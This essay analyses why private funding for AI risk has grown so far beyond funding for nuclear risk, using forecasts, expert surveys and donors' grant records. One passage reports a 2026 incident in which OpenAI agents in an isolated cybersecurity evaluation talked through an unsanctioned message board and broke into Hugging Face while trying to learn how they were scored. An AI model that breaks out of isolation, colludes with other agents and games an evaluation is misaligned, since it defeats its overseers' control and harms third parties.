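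The famine estimate that Robock, Toon and their colleagues published in 2022 is more useful for judging the risk of global catastrophe than the risk of extinction. More than two billion deaths would be about a quarter of humanity, which is far beyond the threshold for a global catastrophe, but nearly six billion people would still be alive. If the estimate is right, nuclear catastrophe is more likely than its doubters think.

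The dispute still greatly affects how the two risks rank. If superforecasters kept their 4% forecast for nuclear catastrophe but accepted the experts' 7% chance that it would lead to extinction, their forecast for nuclear extinction would rise to about 0.28%. Their forecast for AI extinction would then be 1.4 times as high, down from five times. If they put the chance that nuclear catastrophe leads to extinction at 9.5%, the two extinction forecasts would be equal.

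### How the early AI forecasts turned out

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's forecasts, counting each date separately. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this and three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

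This is a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' low AI numbers, but it doesn't show that the worried participants were right. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, because the experts did worse on green hydrogen and capturing carbon from the air, where both groups were too optimistic. Participants with better short-run records were no more or less worried about long-run risks. Predicting an AI's test score is also a different skill from predicting whether AI will cause human extinction.

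A survey after the tournament gives some idea of how faster AI progress would affect the forecasts. The superforecasters who answered it had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.225%. They said the chance would be 1% if AI able to replace human labour arrived by 2070. Under the same condition, the experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. If the superforecasters' nuclear forecast stayed the same, 1% would make AI about 14 times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

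### What later surveys add

The institute's next study of nuclear weapons used a much lower threshold. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. They emailed 514 specialists, advertised through professional networks and required several years of relevant experience. The first survey was completed by 110 experts and 41 superforecasters. The median expert said 5%, the median superforecaster 1%, and a sample of the American public 10%.

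That 5% is not comparable with the tournament's AI forecasts, which count an event as a catastrophe only if it kills 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. The superforecasters' figure is also hard to reconcile with an earlier forecast. In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance of a nuclear catastrophe about eighty times as deadly by 2050. The five extra years can hardly explain why the much deadlier event got the higher probability. The two studies used different samples, so individual forecasters may not have contradicted themselves, but the mismatch suggests that small differences between published nuclear estimates mean very little.

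Estimates over short horizons also differ widely. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear weapon exploding over London. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that their answers ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%, a factor of four million.

Williams and colleagues also asked experts what would reduce the risk. The experts thought a secure crisis hotline linking all the nuclear-armed states would cut it by a quarter, and gave the hotline a 15% chance of going ahead. They thought that chance would rise to 25% if a nonprofit had $500 million to spend on getting it adopted. So these experts believed that private money could make some difference, which a probability of war doesn't show on its own.

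For AI, the institute has moved from a single tournament to a standing panel, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) set up with 339 experts. In May and June 2026, it asked the panel how likely an AI catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10% of people, would be under different rates of progress. The median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2% if AI was still only a capable assistant by 2030, and at 10% if it could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by then. AI has already passed the slow scenario in some fields, so the higher estimate probably deserves more weight.

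The panel also estimated the total risk of catastrophe from all causes. With rapid progress, the median expert attributed 67% of it to AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. That leaves a third for nuclear war, pandemics and everything else, so AI would be at least twice as likely as nuclear war to cause a catastrophe. With slow progress AI's share was about 30%, and nuclear war could easily rank higher. (The shares are blurry because AI might help start a nuclear war.)

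### Who answers these surveys

The highest recent estimates come from people who work on the problem. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, whereas the median superforecaster in 2022 gave a 1% probability of extinction from all causes.

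Much of that difference may come from the word "disempowerment". One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that people would permanently lose control, and was not sure this would be bad. The question also covered every cause and had no separate nuclear figure, so the answers can't be used to calculate a ratio between the two dangers. The sample is also a problem, because few people build a career on preventing a disaster they consider very unlikely. A critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their views and given them influential memos to read. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos.

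The 2022 tournament had a milder version of the same problem. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange-sounding risks. A survey of 738 AI researchers did not rely on effective altruist circles for its sample, and its median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, was still 5%. However, only about 17% of those invited replied.

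Low estimates can also reflect selection. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may seek them out.

The wording of a question can matter more than any of this. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds instead and gave examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. Wording probably sways experts less, but the tournament didn't test this. Karger has said that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

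These problems affect the level of each estimate more than the ratio between them. People who gave high numbers for AI tended to give high numbers for nuclear weapons too. In the tournament, experts gave a probability of extinction from AI eight times as high as superforecasters did, but both groups rated extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons.

### The ratios and the money

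The table divides each AI estimate by the matching nuclear one. A number above 1 means that AI is the likelier cause.

| Source | Outcome | AI divided by nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, 2008 | A billion deaths by 2100 | 0.5 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 5 |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within a century | 100 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 0.5 |
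| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 5 |
| Experts, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 1.5 |
| Experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 5.5 |
| AI panel, 2026, rapid progress | Catastrophe by 2100 | At least 2 |
| Private funding, 2025 | | 15 |

Private funding is tilted more heavily towards AI than the estimates in any of the surveys, but much less heavily than Ord's. A donor who divided money in proportion to the tournament's estimates of extinction risk would give AI about five times as much as nuclear work, but one who used the superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe risk would give nuclear work twice as much as AI. Tractability and neglectedness also matter, so donors need not divide money in proportion to risk.

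How much extinction matters depends on whom the donor counts. Suppose a donor cares only about people alive at the time, and every catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly 10% of them, the minimum under the tournament's definition. The expected share of humanity lost is then:

(chance of catastrophe − chance of extinction) × 10% + chance of extinction

For superforecasters, this comes to 0.56% for AI and 0.47% for nuclear weapons. For experts, the AI figure is three times the nuclear one. If catastrophes of both kinds killed a quarter of humanity instead, the superforecasters' figures would put nuclear weapons ahead. Combining medians like this is only roughly valid, but it shows why a donor who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent might choose AI, while another donor with the same forecasts might choose nuclear work.

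The tournament's participants had to make a similar choice when dividing an extra $10,000. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share, even though superforecasters considered nuclear catastrophe more likely. The organisers also asked them to divide $50 billion as if nobody were yet spending anything on these dangers. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second. They seem to have thought that work on AI risk was underfunded in 2022, but that reducing nuclear risk deserved more money in total. AI's share of real funding has grown greatly since then, so their answer for the extra $10,000 could well be different now.

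### Which came first, the estimates or the grants

The 2008 survey, which rated AI the greater risk, came well before the large AI grants. It also came from Bostrom's institute, which was already working on AI risk. In both 2008 and 2022, the estimated risk of extinction from AI was about five times the nuclear risk, but the ratio of AI funding to nuclear funding rose nearly 400-fold between 2014 and 2025. A stable risk ratio can help explain which danger these donors chose to fund, but not when they started giving or why the sums grew so fast.

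Ord's book came too late to explain the original choice to favor AI, since Open Philanthropy had rated AI above nuclear weapons for the most extreme outcomes five years earlier. The institute didn't publish the tournament's results until 2023, after AI funding had overtaken nuclear funding. Some later donors may still have given because of Ord's figures, and existing donors may have found them reassuring.

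The FTX Future Fund came closest to tying its money to an estimate. In 2022 it offered prizes for arguments that would change its mind about AI. Its own forecast implied a 5.8% chance of extinction from AI by 2070, and one prize threshold was 1.4%. The superforecasters' figure for 2100 was well below that threshold, but the fund collapsed before the institute published it, so it is not known whether the figure would have changed the fund's mind.

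Donors have also paid for much of the forecasting. Open Philanthropy supported the study by Williams and colleagues, and the tournament's organisers left questions about engineered pathogens out of the main event because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information. This influence on the questions would be more troubling if the answers had supported the funders' views, but the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%, about a twenty-sixth of Ord's broader figure, and judged nuclear weapons more likely than AI to cause a global catastrophe.

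Nuclear donors also paid for forecasts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) describes forecasting research that the MacArthur Foundation supported in 1988. In a 1997 repeat of the survey, nuclear experts gave a 29% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047. In 2005, a group of 79 security experts put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20%. Despite these alarming estimates, several large foundations left the field over the next decade and a half.

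Coefficient Giving doubled its commitments two years after the superforecasters' low estimate appeared, which suggests that AI donors don't follow published estimates closely. It may have had good reasons, since superforecasters had underestimated AI progress and the specialists' 3% was still high. But estimates range from a fraction of 1% to 95%, so donors have to decide which forecasters to believe, and advisers and friends can strongly influence that choice.

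## Two shocks in 2022: the invasion of Ukraine and the release of ChatGPT

If money follows growth in the danger itself, it should respond to events as well as to published estimates. Nuclear risk and AI risk each had a large event in 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and three days later Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

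Other changes in funding make it hard to isolate the effects of these two events. MacArthur had announced its exit from nuclear work a year before the invasion. FTX, whose charitable fund supported AI safety and had planned to support nuclear work, went bankrupt nineteen days before ChatGPT came out.

### How experts saw the nuclear danger

In June 2022 Toma, who had spent more than fifteen years in philanthropy, described Russia's threats as the first credible threats by a superpower in decades. She expected worse if the United States and China fought over Taiwan, and estimated that Iran was three to six weeks from having enough material for a bomb. In *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, the careers adviser Benjamin Todd later cited credible reports that Russia had considered using nuclear weapons in Ukraine in autumn 2022.

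The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sets a symbolic Doomsday Clock each year to show how close it thinks humanity is to catastrophe. In January 2023 it moved the clock to 90 seconds to midnight, which The Verge reported was the closest it had ever been.

Andreas Persbo and Conor Seyle, writing for Open Nuclear Network in 2025, criticised others in the field for "alarmist projections" of catastrophe at the start of the war. They also thought the field was prone to the opposite mistake, and compared this pattern to the "panic-neglect" cycle in pandemic policy, where funding rises sharply after an outbreak and then dries up. Nuclear donors do not seem to have responded to the invasion with a similar increase in funding in 2022.

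### Nuclear grants after the invasion

The war in Ukraine didn't change the MacArthur Foundation's plan to stop funding nuclear work. The foundation made its last nuclear grant decisions in June 2022, four months into the war, and scheduled the final payments for the end of 2023.

Ploughshares Fund, one of the funders that stayed, announced $950,000 in grants and cited the Russian threat. In the autumn, a week after Putin mobilised more troops, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nuclear weapons are an ever present danger* appealed to foundations to pay attention, noting that less than 1% of the previous year's peace and security funding had gone to nuclear issues.

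Longview, the most promising newcomer, began considering nuclear grants in December 2021, before the invasion. Its first nuclear grant was $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, an American research group. It then hired Carl Robichaud from Carnegie to run a larger programme, but FTX's collapse left that programme short of money. According to Todd, Open Philanthropy didn't fill the gap because it had raised its standard for new grants and was concentrating on AI and biosecurity.

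Although Todd was asking for about $3 million a year for Longview's nuclear programme, he wasn't sure that nuclear grants did more good than AI or biosecurity grants. He thought they would appeal most to donors who doubted the case for AI safety. The war had made nuclear work seem more urgent to him, but apparently not enough for him to rank it above AI or biosecurity.

The clearest new commitment came in April 2025, more than three years after the invasion, when Carnegie and its partners announced their $10.2 million fund. Axios linked the fund to the war, China's build-up, and doubts about American policy that had started debates about nuclear weapons in France, Germany, Poland and South Korea. James McKeon of Carnegie said new technologies were complicating the threat.

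The first grants reflect these newer worries. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists twelve projects. Three concern weapons or escalation in space, three have China in their titles, and only one has Russia in its title.

The fund also contains less new money than its headline suggests. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) shows that Carnegie supplied just under $3 million of the $5.44 million awarded. The other funders, some of which were already active, supplied about $2.5 million. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish foundation, has since joined. It expected decisions on a second round in late autumn or winter 2026.

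Total nuclear giving may have risen a little after the invasion without anyone measuring it, because the usual estimate for 2023 is based on a pre-war average. But a large increase would be hard to miss, and people in the field didn't notice one. When Ploughshares Fund surveyed 158 of them, two-thirds named declining funding as the field's top challenge.

Donors do seem to have responded when the danger fell. Open Nuclear Network cites a count by Mitchel Wallerstein, then a MacArthur vice-president, that found 75 foundations making grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. Many left as the Cold War wound down, but they did not come back when relations with Russia collapsed. Opening a programme requires staff, contacts and someone inside the foundation who wants it, so it is harder than closing one, which takes a single board decision.

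### What ChatGPT changed

ChatGPT probably added little danger by itself, because it only added a chat interface to a kind of model that OpenAI was already selling to developers. But it revealed how many people wanted such a system, and it pushed rival companies to release their own.

Experts responded mainly by expecting advanced AI sooner. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2022 and autumn 2023, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In the first survey, researchers as a group gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and in the second they gave the same chance by 2047. But the median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%.

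Many experts also became more willing to speak publicly about AI risk. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their signatures made the subject more respectable to donors who had never taken it seriously.

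### AI grants after ChatGPT

The money did not come straight away. Forecasts made during 2023 predicted that the main effective altruist funders would spend less on AI safety that year than in 2022. Lightspeed Grants, a small programme, received about 600 applications for a modest amount of money. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* counted five new grantmaking bodies across effective altruism as a whole since the start of 2023, but at least one was not set up for AI.

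Recorded AI risk funding grew most after 2023. It was at least $76 million that year and passed $500 million only in 2025. If ChatGPT had startled donors into a burst of giving, the biggest increase should have come in 2023.

Most of the 2025 money also came from funders that were in the field before ChatGPT. Manifund lists itself and AISTOF, a fund run by a former BlackRock portfolio manager, as funders that started in 2023. It puts its own 2025 grants at $6 million and AISTOF's at an estimated $10 million. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, launched a $10 million programme on AI safety. These three gave about 5% of the year's total.

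That share may be too low, because some people who give through Longview could be new to the cause. Longview's total for AI safety more than doubled in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation will also be a very large new donor in 2026 if it spends as much as Manifund expects. Still, the growth up to 2025 came mostly from established donors giving more.

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was the main funder of work on AI risk. In *Our progress in 2023 and plans for 2024* (2024), it said that a chaotic couple of years had led it to expand its work on global catastrophic risks. It already knew AI risk well, but the release of ChatGPT gave it more reason to think that its early funding was proving worthwhile.

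### Both dangers in 2026

Most experts say nuclear danger has continued to grow. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates the size of the world's arsenals each year, and its latest count appears in Kristensen and Korda's chapter in *World nuclear forces* (2026). UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) reports the clock's latest setting, again the closest to midnight ever. In AI, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports results on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems.

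| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable nuclear warheads | about 9,615 (January 2025) | 9,745 (January 2026) | Kristensen and Korda |
| Warheads deployed on missiles and aircraft | about 3,900 (January 2025) | 4,012 (January 2026) | Kristensen and Korda |
| China's warheads | about 600 (January 2025) | about 620 (January 2026) | Kristensen and Korda |
| Doomsday Clock | 89 seconds (January 2025) | 85 seconds (January 2026) | UChicago News |
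| Best AI score on FrontierMath's hardest tier | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | QbitAI |

The total number of warheads, including retired ones, is still falling. It was over 13,000 in 2022 and is now 12,187, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old weapons. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) expects the total to start rising in the coming years. (Part of the recent increase in deployed warheads comes from a new estimate of Russian forces, so the table slightly exaggerates the change.)

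China had about 350 warheads in early 2022, and its arsenal has since grown faster than any other country's. It now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. Even with 1,000 warheads in 2030, it would have only about a quarter as many as each of those countries has now.

Warhead counts leave out much of what worries experts. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for 88 hours, and India struck air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, though both governments took steps to avoid escalation. The next month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), nobody outside Iran could say afterwards what had happened to more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for several weapons.

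The clock setting was announced a month before the United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026, so it does not reflect that war. It is hard to say whether the war made an Iranian bomb more or less likely, because bombing can destroy a nuclear programme's equipment but also persuade a government to rebuild in secret. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists was unsure about the 2025 strikes for the same reason.

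AI's capabilities have changed much faster than nuclear arsenals. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), the evaluator METR used OpenAI's records to calculate that the error of the company's base models in predicting unseen text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Safety researchers had warned for years that capable systems might get around their restrictions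 in pursuit of a goal, as these agents did.

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million the following month, but the break-in probably wasn't the main cause. The funder doesn't list the break-in among its reasons for giving faster, and mentions it only because the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a laboratory it funds, helped to investigate. Redwood is receiving more than $70 million over two years, and Coefficient Giving attributes the size of that grant to Redwood's research record.

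### Why the war brought in so little

AI safety had a wealthy donor with years of experience and a staff whose job was to find more grants to make, while the nuclear field had one large donor that was leaving and a newcomer about to lose its backer. The larger AI donor was ready to act on the news, which may explain much of the difference in funding.

The two events also had opposite effects on the prospects for useful work. Toma wanted a new version of the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program but thought partisan politics in Washington ruled it out, and she saw no prospect of a treaty to replace New START. ChatGPT and its successors gave safety researchers real systems to test and made officials more willing to listen. A donor who multiplies importance by tractability could reasonably conclude that AI work had become more valuable while the value of nuclear work had hardly changed.

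That reasoning is a bit too pessimistic about nuclear work. Longview Philanthropy pays for unofficial talks because they can continue when official diplomacy is frozen, and for detailed proposals that governments can adopt when politics changes. Both are arguably most useful in a bad year. The consortium also later found far more promising proposals than it could fund.

Donors may also have expected the two dangers to develop differently. The fear of nuclear use in Ukraine could end if the war ended or people got used to it, while AI companies kept releasing more capable systems and promising more. Coefficient Giving is responding to a danger from AI that it expects to grow. It says that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive now is worth more than money in two years. It also has a team that works out what to do if AI transforms the world within the next few years.

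### Growth, speed and expectation

Experts say both dangers grew after 2022, so growth alone can't explain why funding for AI risk multiplied while funding for nuclear risk stayed small. A more defensible explanation is that donors respond to how fast a danger is growing and how much more they expect it to grow. This fits the timing of AI grants fairly well, because giving sped up most in 2025 and 2026, when AI capabilities were also advancing quickly.

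The growth of China's arsenal counts against this version. The arsenal grew by about 70% in the three years to January 2025, which is fast by nuclear standards, and experts expected it to keep growing. Yet the only notable new fund for nuclear risk at the end of that period was worth about $5 million a year. How fast an arsenal grows is also a poor guide to nuclear danger, because a crisis can make war much more likely within hours without anyone building a warhead. Similarly, an AI system's score on a mathematics test doesn't measure how dangerous the system is.

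The confounders affect the size of the gap only slightly. If MacArthur had stayed at $15 million a year and the FTX fund had survived to give nuclear work its planned $10 million, nuclear donors would have given about $25 million more in 2025, closing about 5% of the gap with AI. But both losses came when new nuclear donors might have looked for an established funder to join, and nobody can quantify the effect of that timing.

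Some of the growth in AI giving also has little to do with AI itself. Between 2024 and September 2026, Coefficient Giving increased its yearly biosecurity grants from $30 million to more than $150 million, a fivefold rise that nearly matches the rise in its AI grants. It is also expanding its work on global health and farm animals. The head of its AI and biosecurity grants, who took over in early 2025, has shortened investigations and cut the number of people who must approve a typical grant. Coefficient Giving approved one $10 million grant, to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute, 12 days after the first conversation.

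## Donors who fund both risks

When one donor funds work on both risks, the same fortune and values are behind all the grants, so any difference in funding comes from how the donor judges the two dangers, what a grant could achieve, and how much others already give. These donors are therefore more informative than a comparison of Coefficient Giving with the MacArthur Foundation, which can't show why AI gets more money because the two have different founders, staff, fortunes and friends.

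This comparison can't show, though, whether a donor would have reached the same judgement with different friends. The donor has the same friends when weighing both risks, but those friends may know much more about one of them. Someone who spends a lot of time with AI researchers will hear about new AI projects early, along with the best arguments for funding them.

Longview Philanthropy, Founders Pledge, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund all fund work on both AI and nuclear risk. All four have ties to effective altruism or to people close to it.

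### Longview's two programmes

Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs funds they can pay into. According to its *Grantmaking*, it looks for neglected problems where progress could come quickly and a solution would have a huge impact. These criteria are close to the ones Open Philanthropy used to choose AI. Longview also counts future generations equally with people alive today. This makes extinction far worse than any other catastrophe, which tends to favour AI.

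It argues that AI systems able to outperform people at nearly all tasks will probably arrive within decades and could be catastrophic. It also argues that the nuclear danger has risen since Russia invaded Ukraine, and that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people immediately and threaten billions more with famine. Its nuclear work focuses on wars involving the United States, Russia and China.

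Longview Philanthropy directed about $100 million to all causes between 2018 and 2024 and more than $70 million in 2025, according to its job advertisement *Business Operations Analyst/Associate*. Manifund puts the AI share of the 2025 money at $60 million. That leaves a little over $10 million for nuclear weapons, biosecurity and everything else, so AI probably received at least five times as much as nuclear work.

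Longview considered nuclear grants because it expected MacArthur's departure to leave good people in the field short of money. Kit (2022), in *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy*, announced that the programme's leaders could initially give up to $10 million. In December 2022, a month after FTX went bankrupt, Kit added that the amount was undetermined while Longview looked for new funders.

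Open Philanthropy had no nuclear programme, but it helped to pay for Longview Philanthropy's. In April 2022 it granted Longview $500,000 over two years to support Carl Robichaud's nuclear grantmaking (Open Philanthropy, *Longview Philanthropy*). It also gave Longview about $3.3 million for running costs.

Longview divides its staff more evenly between AI and nuclear risk than it divides its money. It had two AI grantmakers in early 2025, and by the start of 2026 it had six, alongside four nuclear grantmakers. Longview Philanthropy's *About* now lists ten people on the AI programme and still four on the nuclear one. If Longview's staff thought nuclear work was barely worth funding, they would be unlikely to assign more than a quarter of their grantmakers to it. Too few of their clients seem to want to pay for it.

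In October 2025, Longview tried to find donors by holding a summit on nuclear philanthropy for wealthy people, including signatories of the Giving Pledge, who promise to give away most of their money. Emma Belcher of Ploughshares attended. She called funding for the field "dangerously low relative to the risks" in the organization's *Steadfast in a Fractured World* (2025).

Longview expected to become the largest nuclear policy grantmaker in 2026 and the second-largest in AI safety. Nuclear philanthropy is so small that Longview could do this without dividing its money evenly between the two. In January 2026 Carnegie announced $8.2 million in nuclear grants. If Longview met its target of $200 million for the year and spent 5% of it on nuclear policy, it would give $10 million, which might be enough to put it ahead.

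Longview's split between nuclear and AI funding partly reflects its clients' preferences. They can pay into the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund or the separate Frontier AI Fund, which supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. Longview's staff have more freedom to choose with its public Emerging Challenges Fund, which collected $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025 and made six grants, all concerned at least partly with AI. One grantee was arranging discussions between Americans and Chinese about AI and arms control. But the fund focuses on dangers from emerging technology, so it was always likely to favour AI.

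Longview still seeks new money for AI, despite how much Coefficient Giving spends, because it sees neglected funding gaps. It says the largest donors won't fully fund some good projects, and that others need money from a particular country or a wider range of supporters. It argues that a new donor's money can be several times as valuable in these gaps as more money from existing donors. The argument is reasonable, but much of it also applies to nuclear work, where a think tank that depends on Carnegie could use a second funder.

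### Three donors with less balanced records

Founders Pledge asks entrepreneurs to promise part of what they earn from selling their companies, then advises them on where to give it. It has researched and recommended work on both AI and nuclear war, but members decide where their own money goes, so its giving doesn't reflect a single view of the two risks either. Its known contribution to the nuclear consortium's first round seems to have been just $40,000, since it was the only other named backer of a $440,000 project to which Carnegie gave $400,000. It has probably influenced nuclear philanthropy more through its research than through that grant.

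The Future of Life Institute's stated mission is to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks, which covers both AI and nuclear weapons. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015 for AI safety research, so that gift reflects his priorities more than the institute's. Vitalik Buterin's cryptocurrency gift in 2021 came without conditions, which left the institute much freer to choose what to fund. The institute later awarded about $4 million for research into the effects of nuclear war, including on climate and food supplies.

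That was a large commitment for nuclear philanthropy, nearly three quarters as much as the whole consortium awarded in its first round. But it was less than 1% of the value of Buterin's gift, although the institute didn't spend the rest at once and not all of it went to AI. The institute's best-known work since then has been on AI, including its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems.

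The Survival and Flourishing Fund has the most lopsided split. Most of its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, and panels of advisers help decide which organisations get it. In 2025 it recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations, of which 86% went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. Work on all other global catastrophic risks, the category that would include nuclear war, received an estimated $161,000, or about 0.5%.

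These are estimates, because some of the organisations work on more than one cause. But even the highest estimate for that category is $292,000 and the lowest for AI is $28.2 million, so AI received almost a hundred times as much. The fund used to support a wider range of causes, including work to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Advances in AI are the likely reason for the change. The fund didn't have to drop its old grantees, because many of them switched to AI themselves.

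| Donor | AI risk | Nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| Longview | About $60M in 2025 | $1.6M first grant; at most $2.4M in the consortium's first round |
| Founders Pledge | Depends on members' choices | About $40,000 in the consortium's first round |
| Future of Life Institute | $10M from Musk for AI research, 2015 | About $4M for research on nuclear war |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $28.2M to $30.6M in 2025 | At most $0.3M in 2025 |

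The table's $2.4 million upper limit for Longview is the first round's total minus the contributions from Carnegie and Founders Pledge. That remainder includes money from other funders, so Longview gave less than the limit.

In 2025, private donors overall gave about 15 times as much to AI risk as to nuclear risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund favoured AI by a far larger ratio, and Longview may have too. A difference in wealth between nuclear donors and AI donors therefore can't fully explain the overall gap, because donors with enough money for either risk, and some knowledge of both, still put most of it into AI.

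The four donors reached similar conclusions, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they have talked to, and sometimes funded, one another. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute and finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy helped to pay for Longview's staff.

### The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers

Effective altruist donors have nonetheless helped to create the main new source of money for nuclear work. Longview and Founders Pledge joined Carnegie and PAX sapiens, a foundation linked to Open Nuclear Network, in founding the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, the two-year, $10.2 million fund that Carnegie's president, Louise Richardson, announced in April 2025. (Carnegie has since changed its name, and Andrew Carnegie Foundation's *International Program Call for Proposals* (2026) uses the new one.)

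Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks* describes a group of funders that Carnegie coordinates. An anonymous donor also contributed. Each funder still decides which proposals to support with its own money. Proposals that attract several funders can receive matching money, which gives donors a reason to compare views and spares applicants from approaching each one separately.

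The funders opened their first round in June 2025. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025) offered $50,000 to $750,000 over two years and asked applicants to start with a concept note of up to 1,000 words. The funders welcomed newcomers to the field and asked for bold ideas on topics such as new technologies, arms control, crisis communication and training.

They hoped to decide by the end of September but announced the results in late January 2026. By then they had received nearly 500 applications and chosen 12, about one in forty. The grants ranged from $190,000 to $680,000:

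- The Massachusetts Institute of Technology received $600,000 to study whether inspectors could tell if a satellite was carrying a nuclear warhead.
- The mediation charity Inter Mediate received $440,000 to improve crisis communication between pairs of rivals, such as India and Pakistan.
- The University of Wisconsin–Madison received $491,000 to build an open model of the consequences of nuclear war.

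These are the kinds of work that the donors' theories recommend. A university can model famine or test inspection methods without waiting for the United States and Russia to resume negotiations, and defence ministries have little reason to pay for independent studies of what their weapons would do.

Carnegie still spent more outside the consortium than through it. Twelve of its twenty grants that January, worth $5.2 million, were outside the joint call, and many went to established centres such as Princeton and Harvard. Longview backed ten of the consortium's twelve projects, more than Carnegie did, but Carnegie paid more than half the total. Effective altruist donors therefore contributed more by bringing in new partners than by adding money.

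The consortium has gained at least one member, the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation. The foundation said it wanted to work more closely with leading funders, as part of a wider effort to strengthen international law and security (*GCF joins Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, 2026). This motive doesn't depend on comparing the probability of extinction from AI and nuclear war, so the consortium can attract donors who don't share effective altruism's reasoning.

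In 2025 Robichaud told Axios that people might look back on the launch as the moment that "revitalized" the field. It is too early to tell, because the second call closed on 29 May 2026 and the funders had not announced any awards by early December.

### A shortage of money or of ideas

The first grant round is the best evidence on whether nuclear philanthropy is short of money or of projects worth funding. Longview counted more than $68 million of promising proposals, and the funders awarded $5.44 million. At the average grant size, $68 million would have funded about 150 projects, nearly a third of all applications.

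This evidence has limits. Some of the proposals described as "promising" might have looked worse after a full investigation. Writing 1,000 words takes little effort, particularly for organisations that lost MacArthur's support and are applying everywhere. The AI programme Lightspeed Grants received even more applications in 2023, so nuclear work isn't unusual in attracting many applicants.

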